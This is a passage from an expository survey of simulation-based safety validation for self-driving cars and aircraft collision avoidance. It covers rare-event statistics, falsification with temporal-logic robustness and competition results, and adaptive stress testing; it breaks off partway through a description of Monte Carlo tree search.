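# Searching simulators for rare failures: falsification, adaptive stress testing and importance sampling

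## Why ordinary simulation misses rare hazards

Engineers test aircraft collision avoidance systems, self-driving cars and other machines that can kill people in simulators before anyone depends on them. Simulated crashes hurt nobody, and simulations can run faster than real time. But failures in a mature system are so rare that ordinary simulation may produce none in millions of runs. Several research communities have therefore developed algorithms that search for failures by steering the simulated surroundings towards them. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) review these methods in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*.

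### The parts of a simulated test

All of the methods work with the same few parts, which a left turn at a junction can illustrate. Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Interpretable Safety Validation for Autonomous Vehicles*, simulated a self-driving car turning left across the path of one oncoming car. The *system under test* is the controller, planner or AI model whose failures the tester seeks. Here it combines a standard formula for keeping speed and distance with rules that predict what oncoming traffic will do from its turn signals and right of way. The car it controls is the *ego vehicle*. In one version of the test, the ego vehicle starts 15 metres from the centre of the junction at 9 metres per second, and the other car starts 29 metres away at 20 metres per second. If nothing unusual happens, the ego vehicle waits for the other car to pass and then turns.

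The simulator moves both cars forward in steps of 0.18 seconds. A *disturbance* is anything random or adversarial that the tester allows to vary, such as sensor noise, wind or the behaviour of other road users. In the left turn, only the oncoming car varies. At each step it does one of seven things: nothing unusual, a medium or a major slowdown, a medium or a major speed-up, a switch of its turn signal, or a change in whether it intends to turn. The *disturbance model*, written p(x), gives the probability of each disturbance in ordinary operation. Corso and Kochenderfer gave each medium change a probability of 0.01 per step and each major change, signal switch or change of intention a probability of 0.001, which leaves 0.976 for nothing unusual.

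The last part is the failure condition, here a collision between the two cars. A run that meets the condition is a *failure*. Failures that happen in the same way make up a *failure mode*, such as all the crashes in which the oncoming car signals a turn and then drives straight on. The choice of condition matters because a tester who counts only collisions will record a miss by ten centimetres as a success. Aviation usually uses a broader condition, the *near mid-air collision* (NMAC), in which two aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically at the same time.

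Most of the methods treat the system under test as a *black box*, meaning the tester can run it and watch what it does but doesn't use its inner workings. The alternative is formal verification, a mathematical proof that no disturbance can cause a failure, but Corso and colleagues explain that it has difficulty scaling to large systems. Choosing what to prove is also a problem. In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) point out that other drivers can cause a crash whatever the ego vehicle does, and that "correct" driving is hard to define. For example, a car may be right to run a red light to escape an out-of-control truck.

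The source of p(x) varies. The probabilities in the left-turn example are round numbers. For motorway driving, O'Kelly and colleagues trained models to imitate human drivers in recorded US highway traffic. In a test at a pedestrian crossing, *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) used a normal distribution for the pedestrian's acceleration and for the errors in the car's sensors, but acknowledged that the true distribution could depend on the pedestrian's location and attentiveness. In every case p(x) is an estimate, and any failure probability calculated from it inherits the estimate's errors.

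### How many runs it takes

The simplest way to use these parts is *direct Monte Carlo*. The tester draws disturbances from p(x), runs the simulator, records whether the run failed, and repeats. The share of runs that fail is the estimate of the failure probability, p. Hazards appear in these tests only as often as the disturbance model produces them, which is hardly ever in the left turn example.

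Suppose a run lasts 20 steps, or 3.6 seconds. In about 61% of runs (0.976 to the power of 20), the oncoming car does nothing unusual. Now suppose a crash happens if the oncoming car switches its signal at one particular step and speeds up hard at two others. That exact sequence has a probability of 0.001³ × 0.976¹⁷, or roughly one in 1.5 billion. Similar sequences would presumably cause the same crash, so the whole failure mode would be more likely than that, but a tester could still wait a very long time to see it. Corso and Kochenderfer considered failures under their model so unlikely that they did not use direct Monte Carlo even as a baseline for their method.

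The number of runs that a usable estimate needs follows from elementary statistics. After N independent runs, the estimate of p has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/N). Dividing by p gives the relative error e, which is the typical size of the error as a fraction of the true value:

e = √((1 − p)/(Np)) ≈ 1/√(Np), and therefore N ≈ 1/(p e²).

Estimating a failure probability of one in a million (p = 10⁻⁶) with a relative error of 10% (e = 0.1) requires N = 10⁸ (a hundred million) runs. The precision depends on the number of failures observed. A relative error of 10% requires about a hundred failures, and failures occur on average once per million runs.

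A hundred million short runs are sometimes feasible. At ten simulated seconds each, they add up to about 32 years of driving. O'Kelly and colleagues reported that their simulator ran up to 30 times faster than real time on each processor, and at that rate a hundred processors would finish in about four days. But the computing time needed is inversely proportional to the failure probability, so with p = 10⁻⁹ the same machines would need more than ten years to test one version of the software in one traffic situation.

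Often a tester sees no failures in N independent runs. If the true failure probability is p, the chance that all N runs pass is (1 − p)ᴺ. The largest p compatible with this result at 95% confidence is the one that makes that chance 5%. Since ln 0.05 ≈ −3, this gives p ≈ 3/N. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it has long been used outside engineering. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication and tended to report its rate as zero. After a million simulator runs without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as three in a million at 95% confidence. If the true rate were one in a million, a million runs would all pass about 37% of the time.

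The rule of three applies only to runs drawn at random from p(x). It gives no bound when a search algorithm steers towards failures and finds none. In an overview of the field, the Stanford AI Lab says more research is needed on how sure one can be of the system's safety after such a search.

### The same sum on real roads

The best-known use of this arithmetic concerns road tests. In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, asked how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they are as safe as people. They treated each mile as a trial that either passes or fails. In 2013 the United States had 32,719 road deaths over nearly 3 trillion miles, a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. The probability of getting through one mile without a death is then R = 1 − 0.0000000109. To claim with confidence C that a vehicle does at least as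 well, the tester needs n miles without a death, where

n = ln(1 − C)/ln(R).

With C = 0.95, the numerator is about −3.0 and the denominator about −1.09 × 10⁻⁸, which gives 275 million miles. The rule of three, which divides 3 by the failure rate, gives the same figure. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to drive that far.

That is the most favourable case, since it assumes that nobody dies. Kalra and Paddock also calculated the distance needed to measure the rate to within 20%, and the distance needed to show that the cars are 20% safer than people, with an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. The figures below are for 95% confidence.

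| Aim of the test | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no worse than the human rate, with no failures on the way | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate measured to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate shown to be 20% better than the human rate | 11 billion miles | 161 million | 65 million |

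The middle row uses the Monte Carlo formula again, but with a stricter standard of precision that requires observing 96 deaths. The columns show that the difficulty comes from the rarity of the event. A developer can learn about ordinary crashes from a few million miles of driving, but not about deaths.

The argument assumes that neither the system nor its pattern of use changes. Lorenzo Strigini, who thought the conclusion right, pointed this out on a system safety mailing list, in a comment quoted by Jones (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. Strictly, then, a substantial software update restarts the count. According to the site Understanding Robots, Waymo reports more than 270 million driverless miles through July 2026, which happens to be almost exactly Kalra and Paddock's number. But their number is for miles driven without a death by one fixed system, whereas Waymo's is a running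 total of everything its fleet has driven. Understanding Robots still judges Waymo's total large enough for a rigorous comparison with human drivers. A company that has not yet put a large fleet on public roads cannot collect such data, however, and it needs evidence of safety before it deploys one.

### Rarity in training

The same shortage affects driving policies trained in a simulator. Training adjusts a neural network's parameters in small steps, each in a direction (the gradient) estimated by averaging over a batch of simulated experience. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, divide this experience into normal events, which add noise but whose contributions to the gradient average out to zero, and critical events, which carry all the useful information. If critical events make up a fraction ρ of the total, and individual contributions are about the same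 size in both groups, the variance of the ordinary estimate is at least 1/ρ times that of an estimate from the critical events alone, which is a factor of a million for ρ = 10⁻⁶.

The assumption of equal size is strong, and Liu and Feng defend it mainly for the start of training, when the network's parameters are still random. The factor of a million is best taken as an illustration, but the direction of the effect is harder to dispute. Liu and Feng add that "critical" has to include near misses as well as crashes, because the policy must also learn from the manoeuvres that worked.

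In their paper, they try to define precisely what people in the industry call the *long tail*, the many kinds of hazard that are each rare but together account for much of the risk. When the tail is long, even a Monte Carlo test that estimates the failure rate well can miss most of the ways a system fails. Imagine a thousand failure modes, each with a probability of one in a billion per run, so that the total is one in a million. A hundred million runs would produce about a hundred failures, enough for a decent estimate of the total rate. But those failures would belong to only about 95 of the thousand modes, and the engineers would never have seen the rest.

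### Rare hazards and absent ones

Driving the 275 million miles in simulation would be cheaper than driving them on roads. Koopman and Wagner (2016), in *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, did a similar calculation for New York's taxis, which had one death or serious injury per 134 million miles, and also asked whether simulated driving is accurate enough. The answer depends partly on which hazards the simulator contains, and a hazard can be missing from a set of simulated runs for two different reasons.

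The simulator may be able to produce the hazard but almost never do so. An example is the oncoming car that switches its signal and then accelerates hard. This sequence is among the possible inputs, but p(x) gives it a tiny probability. More runs, or a better choice of runs, will produce it.

The simulator cannot produce some other hazards at all. In the left-turn test, no cyclist comes out from behind the oncoming car, the road is never icy, and the ego vehicle's sensors never measure a distance wrongly, because none of the seven disturbances can cause these things. In their formal set-up, Corso and colleagues hold the system and its environment fixed, so only disturbances can affect the outcome, and a failure is by definition something that a sequence of modelled disturbances brings about. More runs therefore give no information about hazards that those disturbances cannot cause. The rule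 of three's bound, 3/N, applies only to the failure rate in the simulator under p(x), and the rate on the road may be higher by any amount.

A tester can move a hazard from the second group to the first by adding it to the model. For example, *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* includes sensor errors among the disturbances in its pedestrian-crossing test, so the search can combine a pedestrian's movements with faulty measurements. But the tester has to think of the hazard first, and then describe how it behaves and how often it occurs. Each addition also enlarges the space to search. If a car's *operational design domain* (the roads, weather and traffic in which its makers intend it to work) is a whole city, there is no obvious limit to the number of hazards a tester might need to add.

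More computing does not help in borderline cases where a simulator contains a hazard but gives it far too low a probability, or contains it in a form that the real system would react to differently.

Researchers differ over how to respond. Some use falsification to look for any run that violates a stated requirement, since a single counterexample gives engineers a fault to repair. Others use adaptive stress testing to look for the most likely failure, reasoning that a crash that ordinary traffic could cause deserves attention before one that requires an improbable chain of events. A third group uses importance sampling to measure the failure rate, because the decision to put a system into service depends on how often it will fail. A fourth group does not expect any search of a simulator to suffice, since it can find only hazards that someone has built into the simulator.

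## The case for finding any violation: falsification

Falsification is the search for any disturbance that makes a system violate a stated requirement. The tester sets limits on the disturbances but doesn't need to know how likely each one is, and the search stops at the first violation. The first argument for falsification is that the more ambitious goal, proving that no violation exists, is difficult.

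### Why settle for a counterexample

Cars, aircraft and pacemakers are *hybrid systems*, which combine continuous physics with discrete logic. A car's speed changes smoothly, for example, while its gearbox jumps from second gear to third. In *On Optimization-Based Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Ramezani (2022) points out that verifying such systems is in general *undecidable*, meaning no algorithm can give the right answer for every one of them. In *Enhancing Temporal Logic Falsification with Specification Transformation and Valued Booleans*, Lidén Eddeland, Claessen and colleagues (2020), a team from Volvo and Chalmers University of Technology, give the same reason for testing these systems instead of proving them correct.

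Verification is undecidable for hybrid systems in general, but engineers can still verify some that are small or have a special structure. The practical obstacles probably matter more. An industrial model may combine differential equations, state machines, C code and a neural network, and often nobody has a formal description of the whole. The number of states grows exponentially with the number of subsystems. Theorem provers can handle infinitely many states, but they need experts, and Ramezani notes that a failed proof does little to show whether the system, the requirement or the proof itself is at fault.

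A counterexample avoids these problems. One simulated run in which the car breaks its speed limit proves that the model violates the requirement, whatever components it contains. An engineer can replay the run, find when it went wrong and fix the design, which is cheapest before any hardware exists.

Falsification works only for some requirements. Corso and colleagues distinguish safety properties, which state that something bad never happens, from liveness properties, which state that something good eventually happens. A finite run can refute a safety property but not a liveness property, because the good thing might still happen later. Adding a deadline solves this, since a finite run can violate "the car reaches its destination within 100 seconds".

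### Requirements as formulas

Before a computer can look for violations, someone has to state the requirement precisely. Most falsification tools use *signal temporal logic* (STL), a notation for statements about quantities that change over time. Its basic parts are inequalities such as v < 120, where v is the speed. Formulas join these with "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "not" (¬) and "implies" (→), and add temporal operators: □ means "always" and ◇ means "eventually", each over an interval in seconds. Here are four examples, of which the first and last come from a standard test problem about an automatic gearbox and the other two from Corso and colleagues:

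- □[0,20] (v < 120): the speed stays below 120 for the first 20 seconds.
- ◇[0,100] (d < 10): at some point in the first 100 seconds, the vehicle is less than 10 feet from its goal.
- □ ¬(h < 500 ∧ z < 100): two aircraft never have a near mid-air collision, where h and z are the horizontal and vertical distances between them in feet.
- □[0,30] (ω < 3000) → □[0,8] (v < 50): if the engine stays below 3,000 revolutions per minute (rpm) for 30 seconds, the speed stays below 50 for the first 8.

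Few test engineers write such formulas fluently. Lidén Eddeland and colleagues therefore automatically translate diagrams into STL, and engineers can draw these diagrams in Simulink, the modelling software they already use. But one translation method turned a single limit on engine speed, over ten seconds in steps of 0.01 seconds, into a formula of more than 31,000 characters, so the researchers also built templates that produce shorter formulas.

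### From a verdict to a number

A formula is either true or false of a run. A search needs more than that, since almost every run of a mature system passes. Georgios Fainekos and George Pappas published a measure of how robustly a run satisfies a temporal-logic formula in 2006, and in 2010 Alexandre Donzé and Oded Maler published the version for STL that many tools now use. It gives each run a *robustness value*, written ρ, which is positive if the run satisfies the formula and negative if the run violates it. The size of ρ shows by how much. Dreossi, Dang and colleagues, in *Efficient Guiding Strategies for Testing of Temporal Properties of Hybrid Systems*, set out the rules, which build the value of a formula from the values of its parts:

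| Part of the formula | Robustness value at time t |
|---|---|
| Inequality, such as v < 120 | The margin, 120 − v(t) |
| not φ | −ρ(φ) |
| φ and ψ | The smaller of ρ(φ) and ρ(ψ) |
| φ or ψ | The larger of ρ(φ) and ρ(ψ) |
| always φ, from a to b seconds ahead | The smallest value of ρ(φ) in that interval |
| eventually φ, from a to b seconds ahead | The largest value of ρ(φ) in that interval |

"And" takes the smaller of its two parts' values because violating either part violates the whole. "Always" is an "and" over every moment, and "eventually" is an "or" over every moment. "φ implies ψ" means "not φ, or ψ", so it needs no separate rule.

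For the requirement that speed stays below 120 for 20 seconds, the rules give

ρ = min over t from 0 to 20 of (120 − v(t)).

Suppose two runs of the simulator produce the following speeds:

| Time (seconds) | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed in run A | 0 | 40 | 70 | 90 | 100 |
| Margin in run A | 120 | 80 | 50 | 30 | **20** |
| Speed in run B | 0 | 50 | 85 | 108 | 117 |
| Margin in run B | 120 | 70 | 35 | 12 | **3** |

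Run A has a robustness value of 20 and run B a value of 3. Both runs pass, so an algorithm that uses only pass/fail verdicts has no better way to pick its next input than at random. The robustness values show that B came much closer to a violation. If B differed from A only in using more throttle, it makes sense to try even more throttle next. A third run that reaches a speed of 121 has a value of −1, which is a violation, so the search ends.

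The values are also useful before a run ends. The lowest margin so far is an upper limit on the final value of an "always" formula, because later moments can lower that value but not raise it. Dreossi and colleagues use this to recognise a violation from an incomplete run. If the car passes 120 after 8 seconds, it has violated the formula whatever happens in the remaining 12 seconds.

However, the minimum discards a lot of information. A car that touches 117 for an instant and one that stays at 117 for ten seconds both score 3. The minimum also has kinks where the worst moment switches from one time to another, and Corso and colleagues list smooth approximations that are easier to optimise. Lidén Eddeland and colleagues tried an "additive" scoring rule in place of the minimum and found that the better choice depended on both the model and the requirement.

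### The search loop

Because every run has a score, the search for a violation becomes a minimisation problem. Two widely used tools, S-TaLiRo and Breach, work this way. An input generator turns a short list of numbers into input signals, the simulator runs the system on them, and a monitor computes the robustness value. If the value is negative, the tool reports the inputs as a counterexample. Otherwise, an optimiser uses the scores so far to propose a new list of numbers, and the loop repeats.

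The first step is to describe the input signals with a finite number of quantities that an optimiser can adjust, because a throttle pedal can move in infinitely many ways in 20 seconds. If the throttle and the brake can each take a new value every five seconds, then 20 seconds of driving reduces to eight numbers. Other shapes need fewer; a sine wave, for example, needs only an amplitude and a frequency. But each choice excludes some signals. With five-second steps, no search will find a fault that depends on a half-second tap of the brake.

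Simple guesses often find violations. According to Ramezani, inputs at the ends of their permitted ranges are known to violate requirements often. *ARCH-COMP 2021 Category Report* (Ernst, Arcaini and colleagues, 2021) describes a setup in which Breach first tried up to 64 inputs made only of extreme values, then spread further samples over the whole space, to a total of 100. It started to optimise only after these runs, from the most promising of them.

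### How the algorithms propose the next run

*Simulated annealing* changes the current input at random and simulates again. It keeps a change that lowers the robustness value. Sometimes it also keeps one that raises the value, to escape dead ends, but it does this less often as the search goes on. The method is easy to apply to any simulator, but it ignores most earlier runs because it bases each step on the current input.

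*Bayesian optimisation* fits a statistical model to the scores of the inputs already tried. The model predicts a score for every untried input and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. The method then simulates an input that seems likely to score low or whose score is very uncertain. The extra computation is worthwhile when each simulation is slow. Ramezani adapted the selection rule to falsification, which needs only a score below zero, not the lowest possible score.

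*Rapidly exploring random trees* come from robot path planning. A tree search builds the input signal piece by piece, whereas simulated annealing and Bayesian optimisation, as S-TaLiRo uses them, fix the whole signal before a run begins. The search picks a target state, finds the visited state nearest to it, restarts the simulator from there and applies some input for a short time. It then adds the resulting state to the tree as a new branch. Dreossi and colleagues choose targets in thinly explored regions and, among the visited states near the target, prefer one with a low robustness value. The simulator must expose its full state and be able to restart from any point, and not every simulator can do both.

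A comparison of the tree search with S-TaLiRo shows where building a signal in pieces helps. One test system was a counter that goes up by one each second the input is positive and down by one each second it is negative. The counter was required to stay below 150 for 500 seconds. To violate this requirement at the end of the run, the input has to be positive for at least 325 of the 500 seconds, which almost never happens with random signals. The tree search found a violation in all ten trials because it could keep each small gain and continue from there. S-TaLiRo found none because it had to choose all 500 values in advance.

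The order reversed, with S-TaLiRo doing better than the tree search, on a requirement for a car's fuel controller that concerned the average error exactly 50 seconds into the run. S-TaLiRo needed ten simulations on average to violate it. The tree search failed to violate it in a thousand steps because the formula gave it almost no guidance before the 50th second.

Both programs failed on a third system, whose outputs broke their limits only in a mode that required eight inputs to be in the extreme tenth of their ranges at once. Inputs chosen at random meet this condition once in a hundred million attempts, and the outputs presumably showed little sign of the mode before it engaged. A robustness value helps only if it falls as the search approaches a violation. Here, a program that guessed by setting every input to one end of its range or the other would have done better, hitting the right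 combination once in 256 attempts.

*Reinforcement learning* trains an agent that watches the system's outputs during the run and chooses the next input in response. The agent is rewarded for moving towards a violation, so it learns which inputs to choose in which situations. Like a tree search, it can react in the middle of a run, but it doesn't need a simulator that can restart from any state. Its success depends heavily on the reward. A robustness value for the whole run gives the agent little information about which of its choices mattered, so a recent tool, CRLFal, computes the reward at each step from the part that the system's latest behaviour plays in causing a violation.

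### When a formula mixes units

Robustness values have a weakness that affects all these algorithms. Take the requirement that if the engine stays below 3,000 rpm for 30 seconds, the speed stays below 50 for the first 8 seconds. A run violates this if the engine stays below 3,000 rpm for the full 30 seconds but the speed reaches 50 in the first 8. Under the rules above, the robustness value is the larger of two numbers: the engine's peak rpm minus 3,000, and 50 minus the peak speed in the first 8 seconds.

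Suppose the engine peaks at 4,000 rpm in two runs, while the early speed peaks at 30 in one and at 45 in the other. Both runs score 1000, since max(1000, 20) = max(1000, 5) = 1000, even though the second is much closer to breaking the speed limit. The optimiser will work only on the engine until its peak is almost down to 3,000 rpm, and by then the search may have settled on gentle driving that never gets near 50. This is the *scale problem*, in which a quantity measured in thousands hides changes in one measured in tens.

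The obvious remedy is to divide each quantity by its range, but Corso and colleagues point out that the tester may not know the ranges in advance. They also describe a method that scores each quantity separately and chooses which score to reduce next with a bandit algorithm, which learns from experience which of several options works best. The tool ForeSee goes further by never comparing the values of different parts of a formula. It selects one chain of sub-formulas at a time, applies numerical optimisation to the part at the end of the chain, and uses a tree search to choose the next chain.

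The annual falsification competition at ARCH, a workshop on verifying hybrid systems, gives some idea of how well this works. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) includes results for the engine-and-speed requirement and two variants with different speeds and times. ForeSee found violations of all three in every trial, after averages of 108, 149 and 252 simulations. Random sampling also always succeeded but needed 1.4 to 2.2 times as many. The gain is useful but modest, and it seems to make ForeSee less reliable elsewhere. On a requirement that concerned engine speed alone, where no scale problem can arise, ForeSee succeeded in only seven of ten trials, while random sampling always succeeded.

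### What the competition shows

The test problems in the newest edition, from 2026, include the gearbox, a fuel controller, a line of five cars following one another, a neural network that levitates a magnet, the ground-collision avoidance system of an F-16 fighter, a steam condenser and a pacemaker. They also include five synthetic models, which Khandait, Lyu and colleagues (2025) introduced in *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report* because the field had too few test problems. Each tool gets ten trials per requirement and up to 1,500 simulations per trial. In 2021 the limit was 300 simulations. Ernst, Arcaini and colleagues (2022) explain in *ARCH-COMP 2022 Category Report* that the organisers dropped that limit the following year to get a better idea of how hard the problems are.

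The table below gives results for four requirements in the version of the contest that fixes the form of the input signals. Each cell shows how many of ten trials succeeded and, in brackets, the average number of simulations in the successful trials.

| Method (tool) | Speed below 120 for 20 s | Engine below 4,750 rpm for 10 s | Slow engine implies speed below 50 for 8 s | Rule on gaps between five cars |
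|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 0 | 10 (19) | 10 (472) | 10 (37) |
| Simulated annealing (ATheNA) | 0 | 10 (83) | 9 (294) | 10 (92) |
| Bayesian optimisation (ConBO-LS) | 5 (1,132) | 10 (14) | 6 (782) | 10 (32) |
| Reinforcement learning (CRLFal) | 10 (31) | 10 (21) | 10 (53) | 10 (5) |
| Search over the formula (ForeSee) | 8 (473) | 7 (52) | 10 (252) | 10 (52) |
| Language model (GLLMPro) | 10 (1) | 10 (1) | 9 (317) | 7 (251) |

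Random sampling does surprisingly well. Excluding the synthetic models, it found a violation in all ten trials for 15 of the 24 requirements in this version. For those 15, a more sophisticated algorithm can at best reduce the number of simulations needed.

The speed limit of 120 is one of five requirements that random sampling never violated. The ten trials of 1,500 runs covered 15,000 random inputs without a violation, so by the rule of three, fewer than about one in 5,000 permitted inputs break the limit. Those that do are probably close to full throttle with no braking. ATheNA's developers added a hand-written score that rewarded high throttle and low braking, but simulated annealing still found no violation in any of its ten trials.

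CRLFal has the most impressive record. It was tested only on 16 requirements for the gearbox and the line of cars, and it found violations of 15 in every trial and of the other in eight trials out of ten. It never needed more than 53 simulations on average, and its developers had limited it to 100 per trial. The comparison with ConBO-LS, which uses Bayesian optimisation, is not quite fair, because ConBO-LS had to split its 1,500 simulations among all of a model's requirements.

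GLLMPro prompts OpenAI's GPT-5 to suggest inputs, giving it the requirement and the scores of earlier runs. In every trial, the first input it tried broke the speed limit. The prompts kept the original signal names, such as "throttle", so GPT-5 could presumably draw on general information about cars. Its training data may also have included this test problem, which was published long ago. GLLMPro did worse than random sampling on the artificial rule about gaps between cars, where such information helps less.

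Khandait and colleagues declined to name a winner in 2026. Not every team attempted every requirement, and some tools need lengthy tuning for each problem. Success on small, well-known models doesn't guarantee success on an industrial one. Dreossi and colleagues, some of whom worked at Toyota, compared two programs on a diesel engine model with more than 3,000 blocks. Both found violations, but only after the team had set the limits unrealistically low to keep the computing time manageable.

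A reported counterexample has to be reproduced before we can be certain that the model violates the requirement. Since 2021 the organisers have rerun the submitted inputs on an independent checker, and in the first year this exposed configuration errors and numerical discrepancies. In 2026 the checker rejected some results from a tool called FalCAuN, which examines signals only at intervals and can miss what happens between them. It also rejected some valid inputs to the fuel controller, because a file format had rounded a throttle angle just under 61.2 degrees up to the forbidden value.

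### Unlikely violations and empty searches

Critics usually object that falsification may return violations that will never occur in practice. The competition's rules specify ranges for the inputs but no probabilities, and the gearbox problem allows full throttle and full braking at the same time. A search for any violation treats such a run the same as one that happens every day. The objection is strongest in traffic simulations. A search that controls the other drivers without restriction will soon find a run in which one of them rams the ego vehicle, and engineers learn nothing from such a collision.

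One answer is that an absurd violation means the permitted inputs were too broad, and the tester can narrow them and search again. Corso and colleagues mention a driving test that penalised simulated road users for breaking traffic laws, which steers the search towards crashes that law-abiding traffic could cause. Another answer is that nobody has a trustworthy disturbance model early in a design. If a gearbox leaves first gear almost as soon as it engages it, its logic has a fault that the engineer can repair without knowing how often drivers will trigger it.

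Both answers are reasonable for a component like a gearbox. They are less convincing for a mature self-driving car, since a search may turn up hundreds of lawful but very unlikely crashes, and engineers must decide which to address first. Falsification alone does not rank failures, which is why adaptive stress testing weights them by their likelihood.

The objection that a search proves nothing when it finds no violation is harder to answer, as the competition's steam condenser shows. A neural network controls the condenser, and the pressure must stay between 87 and 87.5 for the last five seconds of a 35-second run. In 2021, with a limit of 300 simulations, Breach's developers reported violations in 48 trials out of 50. In 2026 no tool reported any, although each trial allowed 1,500 simulations. According to Ernst and colleagues, Breach's developers had used an input generator that produced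 regular pulses and varied only their timing. The later searches seem to have failed because they looked for the right combination of 20 input values, and only a tiny fraction of the combinations violate the requirement.

Ramezani notes that a set of tests can meet a coverage criterion while a counterexample still exists, so meeting the criterion does not rule out violations. Part-X, one tool in the competition, estimates how much of the input space could still contain violations, but most falsification tools do not. When those tools find nothing, the tester knows only that one algorithm, with one way of generating inputs and one budget, did not find a violation.

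## The case for finding the most likely failure: adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most probable failure under the disturbance model. Ritchie Lee, Mykel Kochenderfer and others developed it to test prototypes of ACAS X, a system that detects approaching aircraft and tells pilots to climb or descend. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was designing ACAS X to replace the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which entered service in 1993. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2015) introduced the method, and *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) gave a fuller account with more results.

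### Why likelihood matters

One objection to falsification is that the search can nearly always force a crash by making another driver do something absurd. Lee and colleagues conclude from this that the search should look for the most probable failure.

Likelihood also matters because fixing one failure can cause other problems. In some of the failures the method found, two aircraft fly level at different heights, and one suddenly accelerates vertically towards the other as they are about to pass. Designers could tune ACAS X to intervene earlier, but it would then also alert pilots in many encounters that would have ended safely. Whether the change is worth making depends on how often pilots make such a manoeuvre, which a counterexample without a probability doesn't show.

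### From a constrained problem to a reward

A simulated run is a sequence of disturbances x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on, one per time step. Each has a probability p(xₜ | sₜ), which may depend on the simulator's current state, sₜ. If the disturbances are otherwise independent, the probability of the whole sequence is the product of these terms. The search therefore has to solve this problem:

maximise ∏ p(xₜ | sₜ), subject to the run ending in a failure.

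Lee and colleagues solve it with reinforcement learning, which maximises a sum of rewards. They replace the product and its condition with three kinds of reward:

| When | Reward |
|---|---|
| At each step before the end | log p(xₜ \| sₜ) |
| At the end, if the run failed | A fixed bonus, R |
| At the end, if the run did not fail | −d, where d is the miss distance |

The miss distance measures how close the run came to a failure. For two aircraft, it is the distance between them at their closest point.

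The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so the step rewards add up to the log-probability of the whole sequence. Since the logarithm is an increasing function and all failing runs receive the same bonus, the failing run with the largest total reward is the most probable one.

This reasoning does not cover a comparison between a run that fails and one that does not. A failure usually needs some improbable disturbances, which lower its sum, and only the bonus and the avoided penalty can make up the difference. The highest total belongs to a failure only if, for every safe run,

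R + d > log-probability of the safe run − log-probability of the likeliest failure.

The left-turn test shows what happens otherwise. Suppose again that a run lasts 20 steps, that the cars are 5 metres apart at their closest in an uneventful run, and that two sequences cause a crash. In both, the oncoming car switches its signal and speeds up twice. The speed-ups are major in one sequence and medium in the other, and each medium speed-up is ten times as probable as a major one.

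| Run | Log-probability | Total if R = 0 | Total if R = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing unusual, no crash | −0.5 | −5.5 | −5.5 |
| Crash after two major speed-ups | −21.1 | −21.1 | 78.9 |
| Crash after two medium speed-ups | −16.5 | −16.5 | 83.5 |

Without a bonus, the uneventful run has the highest total, so an algorithm that maximises the total will choose it. With a bonus of 100, both crashes have higher totals than the uneventful run. The total for the crash with medium speed-ups is 4.6 higher than the total for the other crash, because it is a hundred times as probable and the natural logarithm of 100 is 4.6.

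The first reward, from 2015, gave minus infinity to every run that ended without a failure. That satisfies the inequality but scores all safe runs the same, so the algorithm sampled mostly at random until it hit a failure. Lee and colleagues added the miss distance to guide the search, much as a robustness value guides falsification. The reward does not increase with the severity of a failure, so after finding one, the search only looks for more probable ones.

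"Most likely" here refers to a single sequence of disturbances, which need not belong to the most likely failure mode. Suppose a thousand slightly different sequences lead to one kind of crash, each with probability one in a billion, and a single sequence with probability one in ten million leads to another. The first kind of crash is ten times as probable overall, but the sequence leading to the second has the higher reward.

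### Searching over random seeds

The FAA gave the testers ACAS X as a compiled program whose internal memory they could not read or set. This ruled out methods such as rapidly exploring random trees, which restart the simulator from a stored state.

Lee and colleagues avoided the problem by controlling the simulator's random numbers. A computer produces "random" numbers from a starting value called a seed, and the same seed always gives the same numbers. At each time step, the search picks a seed, and the simulator uses it to draw a disturbance from p(x). The simulator then moves forward one step and returns the probability of that disturbance, the miss distance and whether a failure has occurred. Everything else in the simulator is deterministic, so the list of seeds used so far determines its hidden state. To return to an earlier point, the program resets the simulator and replays the seeds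 up to that point. An engineer can replay a complete failure the same way.

The search itself is a form of *Monte Carlo tree search*, a method best known for its success in the board game Go. The root of the tree is the start of the encounter, and each branch is a seed. Every iteration simulates one complete run:

1. Starting at the root, the algorithm decides at each point whether to try a new seed or reuse an old one, and moves along that branch.
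2. When it reaches a point that is not yet in the tree, it adds the point and finishes the run with random seeds. This part, called a rollout, is ordinary Monte Carlo simulation.
3. It adds up the rewards and updates the average total, Q, for each seed it used within the tree.

The algorithm needs a rule for choosing between new and old seeds, because there are so many seeds that it could always draw a new one and never return to a promising branch. *Progressive widening* allows a new seed only when the number already tried at that point is below kNᵅ, where N is the number of visits. Lee and colleagues set k to 0.5 and α to 0.85, which allows about 25 seeds after 100 visits and about 320 after 2,000.

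When the rule doesn't allow a new seed, the algorithm picks the existing one with the highest value of

Q + c √(ln N / n),

where n is the number of times it has tried that seed and c is a constant, set to 100 in the aircraft tests. The second term favours seeds that have had few trials. Take a point with 100 visits, where one seed has averaged −1,500 over 20 trials and another −1,560 over two. Their scores are about −1,452 and −1,408, so the algorithm tries the second seed again despite its worse average.

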